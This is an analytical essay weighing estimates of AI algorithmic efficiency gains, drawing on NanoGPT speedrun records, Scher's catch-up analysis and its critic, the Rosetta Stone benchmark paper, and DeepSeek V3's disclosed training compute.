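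The efficiency gain from mixture of experts may grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant twofold, but Forethought points to one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. Reinforcement learning may behave similarly, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them, and small models seem to stop improving early. Forethought calls the evidence on this suggestive at best, and no one has measured how reinforcement learning's efficiency multiplier changes with compute.

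Filtering training data can help at low compute but become a disadvantage as compute grows, according to research cited by Forethought. Better data may still account for much of what analysts call algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that it accounts for most. Experiments that hold the data fixed cannot test this.

### Davidson's reply: compare successive models

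Much of the argument about scale dependence concerns a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of this process depend on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of the inputs to AI research

If r is above a threshold, usually 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Scale-dependent methods can make estimates of r too high, because past efficiency gains came while compute was growing, and compute would not be growing during this kind of feedback loop.

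Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but argues that the error is small if companies measure progress the way he expects. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. There are two ways to calculate how much the algorithms improved between the two models.

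| | Using each year's actual compute | Holding compute at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency multiplier | about 3.3 | 2.5 |

A company would naturally make the calculation in the middle column, and Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from it. That calculation includes some benefit from the extra compute. The one on the right removes this benefit by training the new algorithms at the old scale, so it is a fairer estimate of what research would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Moving from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the estimated growth rate, which is what matters for r, by about a quarter.

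The error stays small because the reference model is recent. If the company's 2025 algorithms already include mixture of experts, the method's growing advantage raises both the 2025 and 2026 curves and cancels out. Only methods invented between the two models can add to the error, and they benefit from only one step up in compute. Comparing models a few months apart makes that step smaller still. Davidson contrasts this with a method discovered when training runs use 10^22 FLOP but evaluated only after they have reached 10^25. The benefit of that thousandfold growth in compute would then count as part of the discovery.

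His arithmetic is convincing, but his reply rests on a guess about company practice. It also does little to defend the published estimates, because Ho and colleagues' regression covers eleven years, and outsiders who compare a new model with one from several years earlier face the full problem. A company could settle the question for its own models by publishing both calculations, and Davidson asks companies to do something like this.

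### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest founded by the researcher Keller Jordan, provides a rare record of efficiency gains at a fixed scale that begins after 2023. According to the rules reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, contestants must train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They do this as quickly as they can on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the baseline is a 2024 reproduction of it by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher.

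| Date | Record time | Total speed-up | Yearly factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (baseline) | 45 minutes | 1× | |
| May 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× | 15× |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35× | about 2.2× |

The 15-fold gain of the first year is not the field's annual rate of improvement, because the baseline copied a 2019 design and early contestants could add methods that other researchers had worked out since then. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes how contestants cut the record again after such methods seemed to have run out, largely with improvements that no one had published elsewhere. A 20% cut every three months would amount to a 2.4-fold gain a year, which is close to the average for the whole period from May 2025 to June 2026. These figures therefore show no clear speed-up after the first year.

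Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), gives a much lower rate of 1.6-fold a year. He estimated the training FLOP of each record with help from AI systems and found a total gain of roughly 30-fold. He spread that gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, reasoning that the contest began from a GPT-2 design. This accounts for the old baseline, but a seven-year average cannot show whether the rate changed after 2023.

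He notes that the result is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that he derives from the earlier paper for models of about 10^18 FLOP. He uses the same 155-fold gain as Forethought but spreads it over 2012 to 2023. Over Forethought's eight years, it would be 1.9-fold a year.

The two sources disagree about the gain between 2019 and 2023. The earlier experiments imply 2.85-fold, while a steady 1.6-fold a year in the speedruns would give 6.77-fold. If the lower figure were right, efficiency at this scale would have grown about 1.3-fold a year up to 2023 and then about 2.2-fold a year up to 2026, a marked acceleration. Gundlach instead suspects that the earlier experiments missed some innovations from 2019 to 2023, and that some speedrun tricks would not work on larger models. He does write that progress in the contest "has recently sped up", but gives no rate for the faster period.

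To compare the methods, Gundlach had Anthropic's Claude assign each record to one main category, such as architecture or the optimizer. Architecture, which here includes activation functions, skip connections and similar design choices, contributed the most. He warns that the sorting is subjective because many records combine several changes.

METR (2026) found that the early records came mostly from changes to the architecture, and the next ones from attention mechanisms and the division of work among chips. Later contestants gained more from the optimizer and low-level code. The post on the 20% cut lists rough savings by method, which add up to about 19 seconds from machine-learning changes and 9 from engineering.

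Gundlach attributes only about 1.1-fold of the speedup over the whole contest to engineering that saved time without reducing the number of operations, and nearly all the rest to fewer operations. Large savings of the first kind would have made FLOP a poor measure of progress. The baseline was already fast, so earlier engineering gains may have been larger. To check, he used the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which fell from around $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains about tenfold of the drop and fewer operations about threefold, which leaves a little over twofold for everything else. These figures are rough, so everything else could have contributed almost nothing.

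The contest's fixed rules make the series consistent, but they also exclude much of what has driven progress since 2023:

- Because the model's size is fixed, the series cannot register the growing advantage of scale-dependent methods. Gundlach finds none that clearly belong to that class among the records.
- Contestants all use the same data. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year, but says this is hard to interpret.
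- Contestants aim at a pretraining loss, so the series leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

Some records may also reflect the contest's setup more than improvements in training. The gains are slightly larger for smaller models, and Jordan has said that some of the tricks will probably not scale. As runs get shorter, loading data and starting the software take up a larger share of the time, so contestants can save time in ways that would make no difference to a training run lasting months.

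### Records with help from AI systems

If AI tools were speeding up progress, the effect should appear early in a contest with quick, cheap experiments and an exact score. METR counts four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a human. Teams had built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research, and METR judged their contributions "relatively shallow". Wang (2026) reported that in June 2026 an AI-driven project by the company Recursive cut the main record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

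METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. By that measure, Recursive's record represents about $7,500 of labour, and doubling the speed of the current record would take about $170,000 if the cost of each 1% did not rise. Leading companies spend far more on research. The contest is small enough that a few more entrants, human or AI, could noticeably change its pace, and a faster pace would be weak evidence of what the same tools do inside a large company.

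One track of the contest allows a direct comparison of AI systems with people. Contestants may improve only the optimizer, and the score is the number of training steps. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs in which 18 leading models worked on this track autonomously. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed 36%.

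No model matched the human record, and the agents did not work from scratch. In an earlier experiment on the same track, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to produce new ideas. It also found that they needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working and had to be restarted, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

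## Comparisons of released models by capability and training compute

The NanoGPT contest fixes the size of the model and its training data, which no company does when it builds a product. Outsiders can compare released models by estimating how much compute went into each one, looking up its benchmark scores, and measuring how quickly the compute behind a given score falls. This gives a rate of catch-up progress, which includes at least some of the gains from post-training. For 2023 to 2025 the rate is 16-fold or nearly 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the same data, and both figures are far above threefold.

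### The least compute at each level

Both figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher wrote in December 2025 for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Scher took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, kept only those marked "confident" or "likely", and corrected a few that he thought were wrong. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks.

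He set a capability level at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. For each level he listed the models that scored at least that much, in order of release, and kept only those that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. At level 40, for example, 22 models qualified and he kept six. The line through those six falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed for a score of 40 was falling about 16.5-fold a year.

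| Level | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Period of the records | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26× |
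| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

Level 65 has no slope because only one of the two models that had reached it set a record. The median of the other twelve slopes is 1.21 powers of ten a year, which is 16-fold, or a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted mean, using weights he chose by judgement. He gave no weight to levels 50 and above and slightly less to levels 5 and 10 than to the rest. The weighted mean is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, and the halving time is two months. His best guess, which took other evidence into account, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

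The extremes in the table come from stretching short periods into yearly rates. The two record-setters at level 50 came out 36 days apart, so the slope of 2.1-fold a year amounts to a compute saving of about 7% between them. At level 45 the fitted line falls about 330-fold in under seven months, and extending it to a full year gives the 30,000-fold rate. Without that level, Scher's headline weighted mean would be about 25-fold a year instead of 57-fold, while the median would hardly change. The median is therefore the better summary, and even the sharpest critic in the discussion of the post preferred it.

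### What the starting model does to the slope

A line that begins with an inefficient model falls steeply. The level-45 series starts on 17 February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The difference appears on the line as progress, but it arose because xAI had used far more compute than the level required, not because methods improved tenfold in a week.

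*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries a similar method and gives an even starker example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Carelessly extrapolating from this pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year (5^12). When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the slope at level 50 rose to more than 10^16-fold a year.

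A commenter on Scher's post argued that the whole result came from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which are both widely seen as cases where a company used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined rate would not accurately describe either.

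Scher checked this in two ways. He had already recalculated each slope with one record-setting model left out at a time, letting other models take its place where they qualified. Llama 3.1 405B sets a record only at level 25, where another model has more influence on the slope. Without Grok 3, the slope at level 45 is still 3.5 powers of ten a year, or more than 3,000-fold. The slopes at levels 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and are still 17-fold to 26-fold a year. He then reran the whole analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

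The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it significant that removing what was in effect one data point caused a drop of this size. The critic also noticed that the steepness of the line at level 25 depended heavily on the model at its other end, EXAONE 4.0, a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters. Level 10 has only three record-setters, and leaving out one model at a time gives slopes between 1.15-fold and 10 million-fold a year.

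The dispute weakened the higher figure but not the median. The critic's distinction still matters, because catching up with a wasteful model whose compute figure was published can look fast. That comparison is weak evidence of how quickly developers catch up with the companies that have the best methods, because those companies rarely publish their compute figures.

### Errors in the compute figures

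Missing figures for closed models can push the estimate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's tier, and it plausibly used less compute. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 would not have set a record, and the line would have started lower and fallen more gently. But the critic expected the omissions to make the estimate of progress too low overall, which would be the case if companies keep the most efficient recent models secret.

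Missing data on weaker models also makes the lines steeper. The lines for the first four levels all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because no earlier model in the data has both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, enough for level 5, but its training compute is unknown. The level-5 line therefore starts from the compute of GPT-4, which scored about four times that level.

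A less visible error comes from choosing record-setters by their estimated compute. Models with underestimated compute are likely to set records, while those with overestimated compute drop out unless they are the first at their level. Suppose ten models released over a year all needed the same compute, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. The lowest estimate would on average be about 2.9 times too low, so an analyst would find a nearly threefold gain when efficiency had not improved. This is as large as the yearly gain in Ho and colleagues' regression.

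Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year, which he traced to mistaken compute figures for a few models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. He believes that no clearly wrong estimate now determines a trend line, though ordinary noise remains. Restricting the data to models with "confident" estimates lowers the median to 13-fold and the weighted mean to 47-fold.

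The compute figures generally cover only pretraining, and they leave out the compute of any teacher model used in distillation. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% for the great majority of the models he compared, with Grok 4 an exception.

### Errors in the scores

Some of the index scores, mostly for older models, are estimates that Artificial Analysis made before testing the model, and the data feed Scher used did not mark which scores were estimates. A commenter thought this could be a serious problem because the early part of each line depends on numbers of unknown origin. Scher replied that the scores look reasonable and that results are similar for recent models, most of which the firm did test.

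Newer models also have an advantage on the benchmarks because their developers had more time to train for these tests, and because more of the questions and answers had leaked into training text. Few companies trained models to use software tools in 2023, yet by late 2025 the index included two tests of such skills. Scher accepted both points as limitations, but argued that the aim is to measure how much training compute it takes to match today's models on today's tasks. That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from measuring the efficiency of training.

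One check suggests that deliberate optimisation for benchmarks is not a large factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* splits recent benchmarks into those that leading companies report in their announcements and those they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a gap that could be due to chance. By the paper's formula, 0.12 units is equivalent to about a twofold increase in compute, so benchmark training could explain a little of the measured gain but far less than 16-fold.

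Reasoning models raise a harder problem. Scher scored them at their highest reasoning effort, so a newer model can match an older one with less training compute by using more compute for every answer. His own test case shows the trade. He compared two of Alibaba's models released 7.5 months apart, each near the limit of efficiency in its day:

| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning) |
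|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Output tokens needed to run the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Approximate cost of running the index | $3.40 | $38 |

The newer model outperformed the older one with an eleventh of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of about 47-fold a year. It also cost about eleven times as much to use. Scher doubts that the higher running cost matters for catastrophic risks, because running costs are small next to the budgets of many bad actors. He cites a paper in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. The critic replied that costs matter for the most valuable tasks models can currently do, and that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability.

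### Whether the slopes steepened between 2023 and 2025

When Scher started the series in July 2024 instead, partly to avoid the doubtful older scores, the median gain was 1.22 powers of ten a year (17-fold), compared with 1.21 (16-fold) for the whole period. The weighted mean was 1.85 (71-fold), compared with 1.76 (57-fold). If the rate had jumped in the middle of the period, dropping the early part should have raised the median noticeably, but the median barely changed.

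This is weak evidence against a rise, because the two datasets largely overlap. Eight of the twelve levels have no records from before July 2024, so the restart could change only the lowest four. If Scher kept his weights the same, the increase in the weighted mean implies that the average rate at those four levels rose from about 15-fold to about 26-fold a year. This apparent speed-up may reflect a change of starting model, since all four lines originally began with GPT-4 and the restart replaced it.

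Only level 10 covers the early period alone, with three records between March 2023 and April 2024. Its rate was 70-fold a year, faster than at most later levels. The line starts from GPT-4, which scored twice the level, so 70-fold is surely too high. Still, catch-up appears to have been well above threefold a year before reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

### The forecast for September 2026

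Scher and his critic each predicted the lowest training compute of any model to score 65 by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied saving in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 – 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| His critic | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 – 1 × 10^24 | 12.7× |

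The forecasts are so close that the disagreement was mostly about how to describe the trend. Scher said he had expected the critic to predict slower progress.

The forecast did not come true as worded, but only because the scale changed. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index in January 2026 and has revised it repeatedly since. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the leading models went from 73 on the old scale to 50 or below on the new one. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Alibaba's small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43 on the January version (Doubleword, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*) and 19 on a September version (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*), although the model had not changed.

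A fairer question is whether any model has matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with that little training compute. Many models have overtaken it, and Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page now ranks it 100th of 242 models on the ECI, down from 10th of 142 at its release. But developers have not published the training compute of most of the models that overtook it.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, is a plausible candidate because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Scaling DeepSeek's score of 65.9 down in proportion to the fall in the top scores gives about 45 on the January scale, just above Qwen's 43. This conversion is crude because the two versions contain different tests. If Alibaba trained the model on about as many tokens as Qwen3-30B-A3B, it used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is within both forecast intervals but about four times Scher's central estimate and more than twice the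 critic's.

Qwen 3.8 27B, a stronger small model, came out in August. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). In June the best open-weights models, those whose parameters anyone can download, had scored only 44 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is an open-weights model, so Qwen 3.8 27B has clearly passed its level. However, Qwen 3.8 27B probably took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is too much to count in this comparison. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, that budget would cover only about 1.9 trillion training tokens, a tenth of what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

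The forecast remains unresolved because nobody outside the companies can confirm the size of the saving without training figures. A several-fold saving within the year looks likely, and a 12-fold or 20-fold saving is possible.

### The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*

Scher's method depends on finding models that happen to have reached the same level. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind avoided this by fitting a formula to all the leading models at once. They first placed models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

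score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a constant for how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

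The formula C = k × log F + b divides capability, C, into a part from training compute, F, and a part from the quality of the methods, b. At the central k of 0.168, multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 units of capability, and a year of improvement in methods adds as much as multiplying compute by about six.

That k comes from only 12 models, four in each of three Llama generations. The researchers estimated k at 0.18 for Llama 1, which implies a fivefold gain a year, 0.20 for Llama 2 (fourfold) and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 (20-fold). When k is smaller, compute appears to add less capability, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods. Dividing by the smaller k then raises the result further. The researchers found the Llama 3.1 value suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it.

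They also tried several other ways of getting a rate from the same capability scores.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama generations, following the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same k, following the models with the best methods for their compute | 9× | 3–40× |
| Distilled models included, with Qwen2.5 as a fourth family | 5× | 2–40× |
| k from all models together, following the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
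| k from all models together, following the best methods | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The low estimates and the regression's 20-fold estimate differ mainly in their assumptions about compute. Later models generally had both more compute and better methods. Pooling all models without regard to date therefore attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute, which gives a k of 0.22 and a slow rate. Adding the release date to the regression attributes more of the improvement to methods, and the reported figures imply a k of only about 0.12. The researchers warn that the regression cannot reliably separate the two causes. They prefer the Llama method because models in one generation share the same algorithms and data.

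The last row of the table uses a method close to Scher's. The researchers grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and measured how fast the lowest training compute in each band fell. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 cuts the estimated gain from 300-fold to tenfold a year. They called this approach "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix.

Scher disagrees with them and thinks the direct comparison is more reliable, because it uses far more models than the 12 behind their k. His critic answered that the number of models is not the issue, and that the method is unreliable because its results vary widely with choices that should hardly matter. Scher conceded that no particular number deserves confidence but held that even the low end of his results is mostly above threefold.

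The Rosetta Stone paper also measures the vertical shift of the curve, which is closer to frontier progress. This is the yearly rise in the best capability reached with a fixed amount of training compute. The median rise was about 0.4 units, which at a k of 0.168 is equivalent to roughly an 11-fold reduction in compute. Individual results range from 0.1 to 1.6 units and, like the catch-up results, come from a handful of models at each point.

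### Why these figures do not show a rise from threefold

The rising estimates of efficiency gains don't by themselves show an acceleration, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the Rosetta Stone's sixfold estimate uses the benchmark scores of finished models, and Scher's 16-fold and 60-fold estimates also include distilled models. Scher thinks excluding distilled models is unprincipled when measuring catch-up, since developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones.

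Including post-training would by itself raise the estimate. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's safety policy contains an informal guess, with no supporting reasoning, that post-training improvements are worth threefold a year. If pretraining also improves threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, with no change in either rate. Scher similarly says that one should have expected a figure above threefold even before seeing his results.

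Other recent estimates are no higher than earlier ones. Epoch AI lists an estimate of threefold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 40-fold, from the 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and notes that it includes some gains from post-training. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, the efficiency gain works out at 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This is a five-year average, so the rate could have been higher toward the end.

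The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from comparing estimates made with the most similar methods. Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons of models up to 2023 gave gains of 1.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, while Scher's median for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold a year. The direct method alone can't explain so large a difference, although Scher's noisier compute estimates account for some of it. The rest reflects the switch from perplexity to benchmark scores as the measure of capability, the spread of distillation, a faster rate of improvement, or some mixture of these.

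Scher also compared the base versions of his two Qwen models, which have not been through post-training, and found them very close in capability despite the elevenfold difference in training compute. Reasoning therefore cannot account for the whole saving in this pair. Better architecture or better training data, including text written by stronger models, could account for much of it. The evidence is limited to one pair, which Scher chose partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

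## DeepSeek V3 as a test case

Outsiders have had to guess the training compute of many of the strongest models, but they can estimate DeepSeek V3's from published figures. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 with a technical report that gives its size, the amount of training data and the number of chip-hours. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain based on V3 range from about threefold to more than 300-fold, depending on which earlier model it is compared with.

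### What DeepSeek disclosed

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have slower chip-to-chip links than H100s. The full training took 2,788,000 chip-hours, as Willison noted, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5,576,000, or $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI calculates in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that pretraining took about 2.66 million of those hours.

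The dollar figure covers only the chip time for that one model and leaves out earlier experiments, staff and overheads, which probably cost far more. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute*, final training runs account for a minority of research compute spending at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubles every year. These omissions matter a great deal when estimating the cost of inventing V3's methods, but they don't affect its algorithmic efficiency,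 which depends only on the compute of the final run.

Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by multiplying 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives 250 billion operations per training token, which implies a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, calculates from the chips instead, assuming they ran at 40% of peak speed, and gets about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate implies that they ran at about 23%, which explains nearly all of the gap between its estimate and the comment's.

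Some observers suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI found no evidence of this and thought the reported chip time was, if anything, high for such a model. Amodei accepted the figure for the sake of argument, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on.

### The rate depends on the reference model

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11.5 times as much as V3, and Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model. An 11.5-fold reduction in training compute over five months is equivalent to more than 300-fold a year.

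The closed reference model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic has published no compute figure. Amodei wrote that it cost "a few $10M's" to train and that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, which implies an efficiency gain of 8-fold to 18-fold a year. But Amodei judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by at least a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model only as good as V3 would have cost Anthropic half as much or less. Halving Sonnet's assumed cost lowers the gain to between 3.3-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Because "a few" is imprecise, Sonnet could also have cost anywhere from $20 million to $40 million, which widens the range to between 2-fold and 9-fold.

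Epoch AI compares V3 with another open model, Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. The Llama model took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks.

| Reference model | Compute or cost relative to V3 | Time before V3 | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5× the FLOP | 5 months | over 300× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treated as equal to V3 | 5.4× the cost | 7–10 months | 8–18× |
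| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing for V3's weaker performance | 2.7× the cost | 7–10 months | 3.3–5.5× |
| Llama 3 70B | about 2× the FLOP | 8 months | at least 2.8× |

The highest figure reflects Meta's choice of a conventional design more than five months of progress, since mixtures of experts already existed. Pairs like this one also steepen some of the slopes Scher measured across many models. The lowest figure is only a lower bound, because V3 was much better than the model it is compared with. The comparison with Sonnet is the fairest of these, since Anthropic was among the leading developers, but it relies on a vague cost and one executive's opinion of a competitor.

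V3's release date may also be a poor guide to when its methods first became possible. An Epoch AI author estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. If so, those companies had comparable methods by mid-2024, and the public first saw the numbers when V3 was released.

### Fewer operations and cheaper operations

Llama 3.1 405B and V3 trained on similar amounts of text, 15.6 trillion and 14.8 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the 11.5-fold difference in FLOP therefore comes from the number of active parameters, 405 billion against 37 billion. In most of V3's layers, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to 8 of 256 others, so the model can store a lot in its 671 billion parameters while using only about a twentieth of them for each token.

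DeepSeek also gave V3 about 400 training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinchilla paper recommended roughly 20 for conventional models. Training a model with few active parameters on a lot of data reduces the compute needed to run it, but by that rule it takes more training compute than necessary. V3 may therefore have used more training compute than DeepSeek's methods needed to reach the same performance, though nobody has settled how the rule applies to mixtures of experts.

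The mixture-of-experts design alone probably doesn't explain the whole saving. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixtures of experts with about a twofold gain, which would leave nearly sixfold for V3's other methods, better training data and whatever Meta did inefficiently. The comment in *artemium's Shortform* mentions a paper that puts the gain from mixtures of experts at about 20-fold, but calls that hard to believe because the paper's experiments used at most about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage over Llama 3 70B to architectural innovations and suspects that better data also helped.

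Other changes saved time and money without reducing the operation count. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles a chip's peak speed. The gain in practice is less than twofold, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

DeepSeek also put a lot of work into communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data have to travel to eight experts at every mixture-of-experts layer. Epoch AI calculates that this step alone would have taken more than 11 days over the ordinary network, and that all the communication steps together could easily have taken longer than the actual 55-day run. DeepSeek overlapped the transfers with arithmetic and arranged for neighbouring experts to work on the same tokens, so more of the traffic could use the faster links between nearby chips.

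These savings don't count toward algorithmic efficiency as this field measures it, because a run takes the same number of operations whether the chips are busy or idle. They also seem to have given DeepSeek little advantage over Meta. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, but its FLOP count was higher by almost the same factor, so both companies got about 1.2 × 10^18 operations from each chip-hour. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and engineering roughly made up for the delays caused by its design and slower links, and V3 took fewer chip-hours than Llama because it needed fewer operations.

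### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Anthropic's chief executive wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many worth about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a few tenfold. He guessed that these and other savings together were shifting the cost curve by about fourfold a year. He had reasons to play V3 down, since he was defending American export controls on chips and his company competes with DeepSeek, but he also had access to training costs that outsiders lack.

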